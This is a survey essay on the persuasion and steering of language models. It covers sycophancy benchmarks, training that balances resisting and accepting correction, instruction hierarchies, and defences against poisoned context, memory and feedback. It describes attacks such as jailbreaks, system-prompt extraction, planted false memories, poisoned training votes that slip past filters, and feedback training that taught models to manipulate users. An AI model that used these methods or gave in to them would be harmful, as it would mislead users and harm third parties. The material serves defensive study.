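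In another test, he steered Qwen3-4B selectively, based on whether its first answer was right. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points when he used the answer key to tell which answers were right, but by at most 0.4 points when he had to predict this from the model itself. The model's signals about its own correctness were fairly good, but not good enough to guide the steering.

Steering can also do the most damage where it is least needed. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy. The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing and 5% of the time under a neutral one. On hard facts, steering cut its agreement with correct statements by 30% under the neutral framing but only 3% under the casual one. A developer who left such steering on all the time would harm conversations that had no sycophancy problem.

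Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and he tried only one objection, without a supporting argument. Both the hostile user and the hospital user could offer evidence.

### Persuasion in both directions

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to arguments. Its benchmark, DuET-PD, has 1,300 knowledge questions from 13 academic and professional subjects and 946 safety questions, each with one safe option. The researchers set aside half of the questions for training and tested nine models on the rest.

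Tan and colleagues argued against a model's first answer for three rounds, promoting a plausible wrong option if the answer was right and the correct option if it was wrong. Each message presented that option as correct and usually added an appeal to logic, evidence, experts, authorities or emotion. After each round, they asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation history. The table shows the results after three rounds, averaged over all the techniques.

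| Model and questions | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 55.85% | 51.08% | 85.32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, knowledge | 43.08% | 71.28% | 96.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 37.38% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
| Average of nine models, knowledge | 38.85% | 79.31% | 93.23% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 85.17% | 12.47% | 26.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini, safety | 75.21% | 24.35% | 63.74% |
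| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 72.03% | 94.16% | 71.65% |
| Average of nine models, safety | 70.36% | 52.15% | 54.20% |

Tan and colleagues highlight a figure of 27.32% for GPT-4o on knowledge questions, which is the model's remaining accuracy over all the questions, including those it got wrong from the start. They describe it as how often the model kept its correct position, but that rate was 48.92%. GPT-4o first answered 55.85% of the questions correctly and then abandoned 51.08% of those answers, which left it correct on 27.32% of all the questions. Keeping just under half of its correct answers is still a poor result, but much less dramatic than keeping only about a quarter.

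The gap between the last two columns matters more than either column alone. Llama accepted almost every correction on knowledge questions, but it also accepted almost every falsehood, so its openness was of little use. GPT-4o told the two apart better, by 34 points. On safety questions, five of the seven open models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues see a trade-off between capability and openness to correction, because GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each model was corrected only on the questions it had got wrong, and GPT-4o's were probably harder. All nine models tested are also at least two years old.

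Good arguments didn't help the models tell truth from falsehood. When evidence was added to a bare assertion, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini corrected wrong answers more often, by 7.7 points, but also abandoned right answers more often, by 8.7 points. GPT-4o-mini had written most of the appeals, and one published pair of appeals cites the same journal for both the right answer and the wrong one. A model that can't look up the journal can't learn much from the citation. The open models changed their answers about as often after a bare assertion as after an elaborate argument, and emotional appeals worked worst on them.

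### Training on one kind of persuasion or both

Tan and colleagues then tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B. Instructing it in the system prompt to be cautious and accept correct information made little difference on knowledge questions. They had more success with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One version, Resist, rewarded the model only for rejecting misleading arguments. The other, Holistic DPO, added to these examples others that rewarded it for accepting valid corrections.

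| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: cave rate | Knowledge: correction rate | Safety: cave rate | Safety: correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.65% | 98.74% | 94.16% | 71.65% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.77% | 98.60% | 81.05% | 87.34% |
| Resist | 6.57% | 14.35% | 0.67% | 1.22% |
| Holistic | 73.54% | 89.44% | 13.98% | 70.33% |

Resist training made the model almost impossible to mislead about safety, but also almost impossible to correct. Holistic training cut the cave rate on safety by 80 percentage points and barely changed the correction rate. This is the best evidence here against the claim that a model must become less open to correction to resist manipulation. However, the result held only for safety. After the same training, the model still abandoned almost three-quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions.

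One likely reason is that a model can often recognise a safe answer from its content. Training on these dialogues also raised the accuracy of Llama's first answers to safety questions from 72% to about 89%, so it had learned which kind of option to prefer. To accept true claims and reject false ones, a model needs some way to tell them apart. Llama had no similar cue on the knowledge questions, where the accuracy of its first answers stayed near 37% overall.

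The amount of training mattered as well as the mixture of examples. On knowledge questions, Resist training with a fifth of the data gave a cave rate of 72.14% and a correction rate of 92.25%, both slightly better than with full Holistic training. On safety questions, it came close to Holistic training, with a cave rate of 13.64% and a correction rate of 64.76%. Some of the apparent benefit of balanced examples may therefore come from not training the model too heavily in one direction. With the full set of examples, however, only the balanced mixture kept the model open to correction.

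An earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), similarly found that models trained only to resist persuasion lost their ability to accept right answers, while models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. When a strong and a weak model discussed a question as a team, teams trained on both did well whichever model spoke first, while the accuracy of teams trained on only one depended on the order.

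The training that Huang and colleagues used to make GPT-4o-mini more robust therefore looks riskier. Every model answer in their template restates the correct option and describes the opposing argument as a rhetorical technique rather than factual evidence. That description is accurate for their misleading arguments, but a model could easily learn to apply it to valid corrections too.

### How many users are honest?

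Whether openness pays depends on who is objecting. As an illustration, suppose that a share p of users are honest and object only when the model is wrong, while the rest are hostile and object only when it is right. The expected change in accuracy is then

p(1 − a)c − (1 − p)ak

and it is zero when

p = ak / [(1 − a)c + ak]

GPT-4o's results on knowledge questions imply that persuasion would improve its answers on average if more than about 43% of users were honest. On safety questions, the break-even share of honest users rises to 73%, even though GPT-4o gave in much less often. This is because it had few wrong answers for honest users to correct, and it accepted only about a quarter of their corrections.

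The same calculation can compare the versions of Llama. This table gives the expected accuracy on safety questions after users have had their say.

| Share of honest users | Original | Resist | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.0% | 89.5% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 89.8% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

Holistic training starts to outperform Resist training when about two-thirds of users are honest. A hospital's staff would probably meet that condition, but the strangers who talked to Tay might not have. The best balance for a private assistant could therefore be a bad one for a public chatbot.

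The illustration doesn't account for honest users sometimes being wrong, or for hostile ones trying again after a failure or concentrating on the one question they care about. It also gives a planted error the same weight as an uncorrected one. If a planted error did ten times as much harm, GPT-4o's break-even share on knowledge questions would rise from 43% to 88%.

### Questions without an answer key

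All of these rates depend on an answer key. Lee and Tan's team could call one change a correction and another a mistake because someone had already marked the right option. On the safety questions, that option reflects the benchmark designers' judgement about what a model ought to say.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic if the user gave some cue, the model moved towards the user because of it, and the reply became worse by some standard. Agreement alone doesn't meet this test, so a model that politely gives in on a matter of taste isn't at fault. But somebody still has to supply the standard for judging whether a reply became worse.

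Parts of the running examples do have right answers. If a note doesn't mention a nurse's gender or accuse a person of a crime, a draft that adds either is wrong, and a developer can count how often that happens. Other changes are harder to score. Suppose a second member of the hospital's staff says the notices should call women nurses "she", because using names and "they" hides the fact that women do most of the work. A colleague might reasonably disagree. Without a right answer, the developer can't tell whether a model that changes its drafts has given in to pressure or corrected a mistake, and so can't assign values to a, c and k in the formula.

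## Measures that resist some steering and allow the rest

A developer who can't classify every change as a correction or a mistake can still decide which text can influence a model. Training against many-shot prompts and Holistic DPO both change how the model responds to a whole style of prompt, regardless of who wrote it. Other measures depend on where the text came from, what it contains or how long its effect lasts.

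### Ranking the sources

Early chat models often gave a developer's system message no more weight than text from a stranger's web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a ranking in which the system message comes first, then the user, then text from tools such as web search. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore one that conflicts with them. For example, if the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman, it should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish but refuse when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

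The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both cases. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. Robustness improved by up to 63% on attacks such as attempts to extract a secret system message, and by more than 30% on jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

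OpenAI has since added a developer message between the system and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible replies, B₀, and narrows them down. Each role i, in order of rank, allows a set of replies Cᵢ:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A user's instruction therefore counts whenever some reply satisfies both it and everything ranked above it.

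Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, while a second model kept writing new attacks on it. Its average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also became slightly worse for honest users. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

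Models differ greatly in how consistently they put system messages above user messages. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to use a bulleted list or a numbered one, with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. Depending on the model, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of conflicts. Every model followed the instructions well over 90% of the time when nothing conflicted with them, so the instructions themselves weren't too hard.

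Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score, yet a probe of its internal activations predicted which side of a conflict would win with 97% accuracy before the model wrote anything. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%. The researchers then averaged four probes, one for each of four conflicts, and added the resulting direction while the model ran. This raised the system message's share of wins from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a direction that predicts the outcome well may not control it well. All the conflicts concerned things like format and style, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work on meaning or safety.

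In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), robustness also varied across leading models, and between conflicts with users and conflicts with tools. Better training data may help. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports gains on realistic tests after adding training examples of conflicts between whole goals, which earlier training sets had neglected.

The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged text will give more influence to anything labelled privileged, including a stranger's text that the software has mislabelled. And a ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, whereas the planted pages about blizyester gave a false fact that no instruction from the user contradicted.

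### Judging the text itself

A company can also check what the text contains. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, studied what happens when good and bad text reach a model together, and described the result with a rule from animal psychology. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the change in an animal's association with a cue, such as a bell before food, after one more experience:

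ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γΣVⱼ)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association with cue i, and the sum covers all the other cues. αᵢ measures how noticeable the cue is, β measures how fast the animal learns, and λ is the maximum total association the cues can share. γ sets how strongly the cues compete and is normally 1. An animal that already expects food when it hears a bell learns little about a light that comes on at the same time, because the bell's association already accounts for most of λ.

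For a language model, Wang and colleagues let Vᵢ stand for the probability that the answer draws on text of type i. These probabilities add up to about 1, and λ is 1, so the rule becomes

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

The paper divides by 1 − γ, but its own assumptions imply multiplying by it. With multiplication, the usual γ of 1 would make the change zero, so the borrowed rule works here only if γ is smaller. In either version, a type of text gains more when it has little influence so far. If αᵢβ(1 − γ) is 0.2, one more piece adds 19 percentage points to a type with 5% of the influence and 1 point to a type with 95%.

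To test this, the researchers built the Poisoned Context Testbed, which pairs 7,600 queries with relevant text and with private data, fake news, hate speech or false facts. They gave models 20 pieces of text at a time and varied how many were bad. GPT-4o scored each reply on how well it agreed with a reference answer and how well it avoided the bad material. The reply's quality is the average of the two scores. The table shows the results for Qwen2, a small open model.

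| Share of bad text | No defence | Filtering | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 57.1 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

Without a defence, the first bad piece caused a drop of 12.2 points, and the next eighteen together caused a further drop of 14.1. This also explains why filtering did poorly. The filter had the model label each piece and removed those labelled bad, but the few bad pieces it missed still had a large effect.

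RW-Steering fine-tunes the model to state which pieces of its context it considers inappropriate and then answer, in the same reply. Further training examples contain at most three inappropriate pieces, in varying positions, so that the model learns to resist any it fails to identify.

Wang and colleagues report that their best model's quality improved by 39.8%, a relative gain averaged over the different mixtures. Qwen2's average rose from about 56 to 76 points, or 36%. The scores may also overstate the improvement. Human ratings of a sample of Gemma-2-2B's replies implied a gain of 7.8 points, while GPT-4o's ratings implied a gain of 18.4. All the fine-tuned models had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

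Rare text can also be a useful correction, like the one counterexample among the "cat" labels in Liu's experiment. A defence that discounted all rare text would discard such corrections, so it has to be based on the text's content.

That judgement takes computing time. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that having a model screen every page a research agent retrieved would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls. Screening only text written by users, such as forum posts, would add 7% to 11%. A filter that needs less computation, which removes text that is hard for a model to predict, was more likely to remove honest posts than planted text because the planted text was more fluent.

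### Changing the internal numbers

Activation steering seems well suited to selective resistance, since a developer can look for a direction that affects one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether steering is this selective. They tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five ways of finding a direction on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

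One method was designed to protect the refusal of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised compliance with a difficult set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%, while the model's safety score on plain harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. A developer who tested only plain requests might have missed the larger drop, from 0.55 to 0.30, that Goyal and Daumé found when they put known jailbreaks in front of the harmful requests. All five methods lowered this model's safety score against jailbreaks by 35% to 55% of its original value.

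This is probably because a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request much as it represents a harmless one. The internal numbers for disguised and innocent requests were close, so a push towards compliance affected both.

Their second experiment tests openness to correction more directly, by steering models to accept an updated fact in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. The steered models accepted more updates and could still answer from their own knowledge when the prompt contained no facts, but they also became easier to mislead with irrelevant or distracting text. The experiment shows the trade-off that Millière described in 2023, though only in small models and for one kind of intervention.

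An intervention can do less damage if it stays off most of the time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their internal numbers. The difference between the ordinary assistant and the average character gave them a direction, v. Their method, called activation capping, sets a floor, τ, on how far the internal numbers, h, lie along that direction:

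h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along v. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. At a position of 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. At 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5.

Without capping, jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models Lu and colleagues studied. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models they tested it on, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering overall scores for following instructions, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best settings using the same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. They didn't test creative writing, where users often have good reason to want another voice.

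In one example, researchers prompted Llama to play an author who wanted women subjugated, then asked how institutions should allow for women's limitations. Llama proposed restricting women to advisory roles in politics. When the researchers steered it towards the assistant direction, it dropped the persona and suggested education and reducing bias. But its answer kept part of the persona's premise, because it still mentioned women's "perceived skill gaps".

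Models can also leave the assistant role without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the role during coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like talks and discussions about AI consciousness. In *ContextEcho*, however, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift in a real coding session with 1,242 user turns. They copied the session at various points and asked each copy something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language. Compared with filler text of the same length, the session made 17 of 23 models answer less like an assistant, by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3.

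The drift often appeared early, and summarising the session to save space didn't reliably remove it. Inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role mostly did, though control exchanges suggest that almost any interruption might work, whatever it contains. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which used simulated conversations and assigned personas, instructions about the specific behaviour that had slipped slowed the decline by 87%, compared with 22% to 38% for repeating the whole persona or asking the model to reflect. Both studies measured a model's manner, and a model that names a favourite language may still judge nationalities exactly as it did before.

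### Limiting what lasts

A planted judgement does less harm if it disappears with the conversation. If an assistant keeps memories between conversations, users can correct only the ones they know about. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 96% of the ChatGPT memories examined were created without a detectable request from the user. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites evidence that people rated chatbots more highly when they could see the stored memories and less highly when they couldn't, and that users often misunderstand what deletion does.

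Deleting a note may not remove the information in it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models retained information even after replying that they had forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match a deletion request leaves later messages that depend on them. Ohrimenko's system records these dependencies and achieves a high deletion rate while keeping the assistant useful.

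An assistant can also record where each memory came from. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in a memory product made by the author's company. The attack added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, which made up 1.2% of the stored text. Accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The product's content screening rejected none of the statements, because nothing was wrong with them except that they were false.

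The product's second defence ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust in the source + other terms

The user's own messages have a trust score of 0.7, and outside text has a trust score of 0. All else being equal, an outside memory ranks above one of the user's only if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that threshold is 0.175. The false statements echoed the wording of the questions, and their similarity scores were higher by 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference.

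Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475. But in another test, with no attack and with the true answers in outside text, the same weights cut accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042 because none of those answers ranked high enough to reach the model. Karunanidhi, who makes the product, suggests limiting how much of the context outside text can fill instead of lowering its score, but hasn't tested this.

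Other designs have done better. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), taking a memory's source into account cut the success rate of planted memories from about 0.8 to zero in small models, though forged sources weakened the protection. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) warns against estimating a memory's trustworthiness from its text alone, because a confidently worded falsehood scores well. It proposes capping that estimate at the level of trust in the source.

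The "Summarize with AI" buttons would probably get past all of these measures unless the software also recorded that a user's message came from a link.

These defences run all the time, mostly when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four of them on ordinary conversations. One asked a model whether each retrieved memory could be trusted. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Average accuracy didn't measurably fall, and all four defences together used only 4.5% more tokens. But a single removal can still cause an error even when average accuracy holds steady. If the filter dropped the hospital user's note about pronouns, the next draft could go back to "she".

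Screening feedback before training is harder still. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used ordinary votes, which filters built to catch offensive or odd text may not flag. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), filters based on word lists rejected none of the planted training dialogues, and a safety model rejected 0.4% to 0.6%. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a filter that discarded the half of the training data the model predicted worst. The filter removed 48% of the planted examples, about the same share as discarding half the data at random would remove.

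In an older experiment with feedback from simulated users, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), judge models vetoed problematic examples before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but it sometimes taught the model to manipulate users more subtly. Limiting the number of votes per account might work better against a single attacker, but *LLM Hypnosis* didn't test such a limit.

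### The two prompts compared

None of these studies tested the nurse and nationality prompts, so the table gives predictions.

| Measure | Hospital user's examples | Hostile user's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source ranking alone | Still work | Still work |
| Source ranking, plus a system rule that drafts add nothing about a person beyond the note | Still work | Fail, if the model obeys the rule |
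| Filtering each piece of text | Still work | Still work if each report is accurate |
| Activation capping or role reminders | Little effect | Little effect |
| Visible memory with recorded sources | The user can keep and check the correction | The slant can persist, but only in that user's account |
| Feedback screening | No effect on the current draft | No effect on the current draft |

Source ranking alone can't distinguish the two users because they have the same rank. Filtering judges each piece on its own, but the hostile user's slant comes from the selection of twelve accurate reports. Capping would do little because drafting a notice is ordinary work for an assistant.

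The system rule does separate them, and it doesn't require the model to guess anyone's motives. A draft that calls a nurse "she" and a draft that calls a stranger a criminal both break the rule if the note doesn't support them. The rule would suit a tool for writing notices much better than one for writing novels. Its effectiveness also depends on the model, because some models followed the system message in only a tenth of conflicts over something as simple as format. The hierarchy training described here mostly used explicit instructions, so a developer would need to check that the model still follows the rule after seeing a dozen examples that implicitly break it.

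The hostile user could get around the rule by writing the accusation into the note. The model would then repeat a claim the user had already made, which is a smaller failure than inventing one about the next person of that nationality.

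## Which subjects users should be able to steer

A rule against adding anything about a person to a draft protects strangers only if users can't turn it off. The companies that train the models have published their own positions on which rules users may change.

### What developers let users change

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The version dated 27 October 2025 sets out five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

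| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with catastrophic weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI and the business that deploys the model | The job the business gives the model |
| User | The business or the user, by saying so | Approaching questions objectively |
| Guideline | The business or the user, by saying so or through context | Avoiding swearing |

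Web pages and other tool results have no authority of their own, and neither does text that a user quotes.

For steering by example, the distinction between guidelines and user-level defaults matters most. Users can override a guideline without mentioning it, as when a request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A user-level default changes only when someone asks for the change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can tell the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear.

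On this reading, the hospital user's dozen examples are enough to change a draft's wording, but the hostile user's twelve drafts are not enough to change how the model portrays a nationality. The hostile user would have to ask for the slant openly, and a model or a reviewer could then object. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the experiments with examples suggest that context alone still changes many models' behavior substantially.

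The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that an inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction from the same level or above. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. That distinction wouldn't stop the advertisers' hidden messages, because they appear to the model as the user's own words.

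Anthropic published its current constitution for the Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic can add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, provided they don't conflict with the constitution. A few hard constraints apply whoever is asking, including never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

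Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 to set limits for its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

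The three companies' firmest rules therefore concern weapons and human control. How a model describes a group of people mostly falls under less firm rules, which can be changed. OpenAI, though, commits never to let its models be used for "persecution" or "targeted or scaled exclusion", which would cover a campaign to drive a nationality out of a city's housing but probably not a single slanted notice.

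OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude in the middle because it expects any that restrict their users too much to lose those users to competitors. This competition protects customers, but it doesn't protect the person described in a notice, who isn't a customer and can't switch to another product.

### Who should set the bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, consider models that adapt to each user. An ordinary model's probability for the next word, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎), depends on the words before it. A personalised model's probability, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, U), also depends on the user, U. In principle, U could help distinguish two people of the same rank who send prompts in the same format. In practice, it would mostly record their preferences, and the hostile user's preferences are a poor guide to what he should get.

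They propose three tiers of limits, where no lower tier may break a rule from a higher one:

- Law sets the outer limit. No one may personalise a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material.
- Companies and developer communities set their own limits on content that is legal but risky or disputed. One developer might allow far-left or far-right values, and another only centrist ones.
- Users control the rest, including reading level, style and what the model remembers.

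Most value-laden associations fall in the middle tier, where the decision depends on a company's ethics, its community's norms or its profits. The scheme establishes who decides, but not what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues briefly draw on political philosophy to address that question. They read Mill as permitting any personalisation that harms nobody else, and Kant as permitting what everyone could consistently do without injuring others' dignity. Either principle would rule out the hostile user's notices.

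Kirk and colleagues suggest that Rawls might defend a model that represents its user's political views, as long as society stays stable, whereas Sandel and Habermas would want personal choices to strengthen the common good. A model that only argues its user's side would meet Rawls's standard more easily than Sandel and Habermas's.

Pluralists about values want users to have more control. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for models to accommodate disagreement. A model asked about abortion could lay out the range of reasonable positions, argue from whichever position the user names, or give different answers in the proportions found in some population. The paper's case for steerable models is strong where people disagree for good reasons, because any single answer leaves many of them out. Kirk and colleagues note that companies have typically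 trained models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, while hundreds of millions use the resulting models. They cite an earlier model that prioritized Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

The case for firm common limits starts from the fact that even the most generous pluralism requires someone to decide which positions count as reasonable. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* compares rules for models with human moral codes, which make people predictable and also forbid them to harm or exploit one another. Bans on helping with weapons or suicide are meant to prevent harm. They have to hold when users argue against them, because otherwise they restrain only the users who don't argue. The people they protect are often outside the conversation and can't object.

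Pluralists and defenders of firm limits are partly talking about different subjects. Few people on either side want users to steer a model's advice on nerve agents, or want the model to treat one view of tax as correct. They disagree mainly about subjects such as medicine and social groups, where questions of fact and value overlap and answers can cause harm.

### Five tests

Five questions help to place a subject:

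- Can someone outside the conversation check the claim? If so, evidence should settle it, whoever the user is.
- Who suffers if the change is wrong? People may take risks with their own interests that they may not take with a stranger's.
- Does the change end with the conversation, or does it persist or reach other people?
- Can anyone undo the damage? A user can delete a stored note in seconds, but nobody can recall a dose that a patient has swallowed.
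- Does the user have standing to decide? A nurse can say which pronoun a notice should use for her, and a hospital can choose its house style.

A change that would affect many people should be checked first, but its reach alone is no reason to refuse it, because good corrections spread too. Suppose that one proposed change in five is wrong, and that checking a change is as much of a burden as ten people receiving a wrong answer. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 50 people would receive the change, because an unchecked change would give more than ten of them a wrong answer on average. A change confined to one person's conversation is far below that threshold, while a vote that helps retrain a model for everyone is far above it.

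Some of these questions matter more than others. If steering could cause severe, irreversible harm to others, a fixed limit is justified, even if most of the users who run into it are honest. When less is at stake, the next question is whether the user's claim can be checked, because good evidence removes the need to trust the person who offers it. Most of the remaining cases depend on whether the user has standing to decide the matter.

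| Subject | What users should be able to change | What should hold | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and local terms | Nearly everything, including by example | The deploying business's house rules | Standing |
| Checkable facts | The answer, by offering evidence | The answer, if the user only insists | Checking |
| Medical and safety advice | The detail, and choices about their own care | Doses, warnings and stated risks | Harm and reversal |
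| Contested politics | The perspective of a text they request | An objective default | Standing |
| Descriptions of social groups | Terms for themselves, and unsupported assumptions | No traits added to a person because of their group | Harm |
| Dangerous capabilities | Very little | Refusal of practical help | Reversal |
| The model's own stated values | The values of a character it plays | The limits on what it will do | Reach |

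### The tests applied

Style is the easiest subject to let users steer. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in October 2026 so that style could follow people's preferences. A British hospital can ask for "A&E" and an American one for "ER", and pasting in a few examples is a good way to do so. Some terms imply a judgement, though. Two users may each insist on their local name for a disputed territory, in which case the choice of name is political.

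The hospital colleagues' disagreement over "she" is a milder case because either policy does little harm. The hospital publishes the notices, so it is entitled to choose, but it should use a nurse's pronoun if the nurse has stated one.

Users should be able to correct a model on checkable facts. If a user disputes the melting point of iron, the model should recheck its answer, and change it if the user provides a reliable source showing it was wrong. Repeating the objection adds no evidence. A user may well have better information than the model about events since its training, so a model that never accepted factual corrections would become steadily less accurate.

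Claims about private people are harder to handle because the person described bears the harm and there is often no public record to check. OpenAI says its models should avoid errors such as giving inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. A model can still include a user's claim in a draft as an allegation, without treating it as established or saving it to memory.

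Medical advice combines checkable facts with personal choices. An adult may decline a treatment, and a model that keeps arguing with them oversteps. But their decision doesn't change the risk of declining, so the model should keep stating that risk accurately, however often they object. Firmness matters here because most of the older models that Huang and colleagues tested were easiest to mislead about medicine. OpenAI also promises users of its own consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety information, which limits how far a user's preferences should change that information.

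A business that deploys a model can reasonably change more of its behavior than a user can. A hospital that gives a model to its pharmacists can ask for dosing details that a general chatbot would leave out, because the hospital knows who its staff are and is responsible for what they do. The model can't check whether a stranger who types "I'm a pharmacist" is telling the truth.

The rule that users must ask for a perspective is useful in politics because it forbids the unrequested tailoring to students' politics that Jain and colleagues found. A student could ask for the socialist or the conservative case, and would otherwise get an explanation meant for anyone. Political questions also involve facts that can be checked. A user may choose to oppose immigration, but that choice shouldn't change what the model reports about immigrants and crime rates.

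Descriptions of social groups need the most care, because the people described bear the harm and are rarely present. A deaf user should be able to say whether to write "deaf" or "Deaf" when the text is about them, and anyone should be able to point out that a draft assumes something its source doesn't say. But no user should be able to decide that the next person of some nationality is a criminal. Statistics about groups can be checked and should stay open to correction, but they don't justify a claim about an individual. Users should be able to remove such claims, as the hospital user's correction does, but not add them, as the hostile user's examples do.

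Users should have the least room to steer a model on dangerous capabilities. A model can't reliably distinguish an honest vaccine researcher from someone who has copied the researcher's vocabulary, and a single mistake could kill a great many people. It should therefore refuse some honest users rather than rely on what users say about themselves. The limits are less clear in cybersecurity, where people defending a network often ask the same questions as people attacking it. That may be why Anthropic handles cybersecurity requests through guidelines it can revise and reserves its hard constraints for the worst cases.

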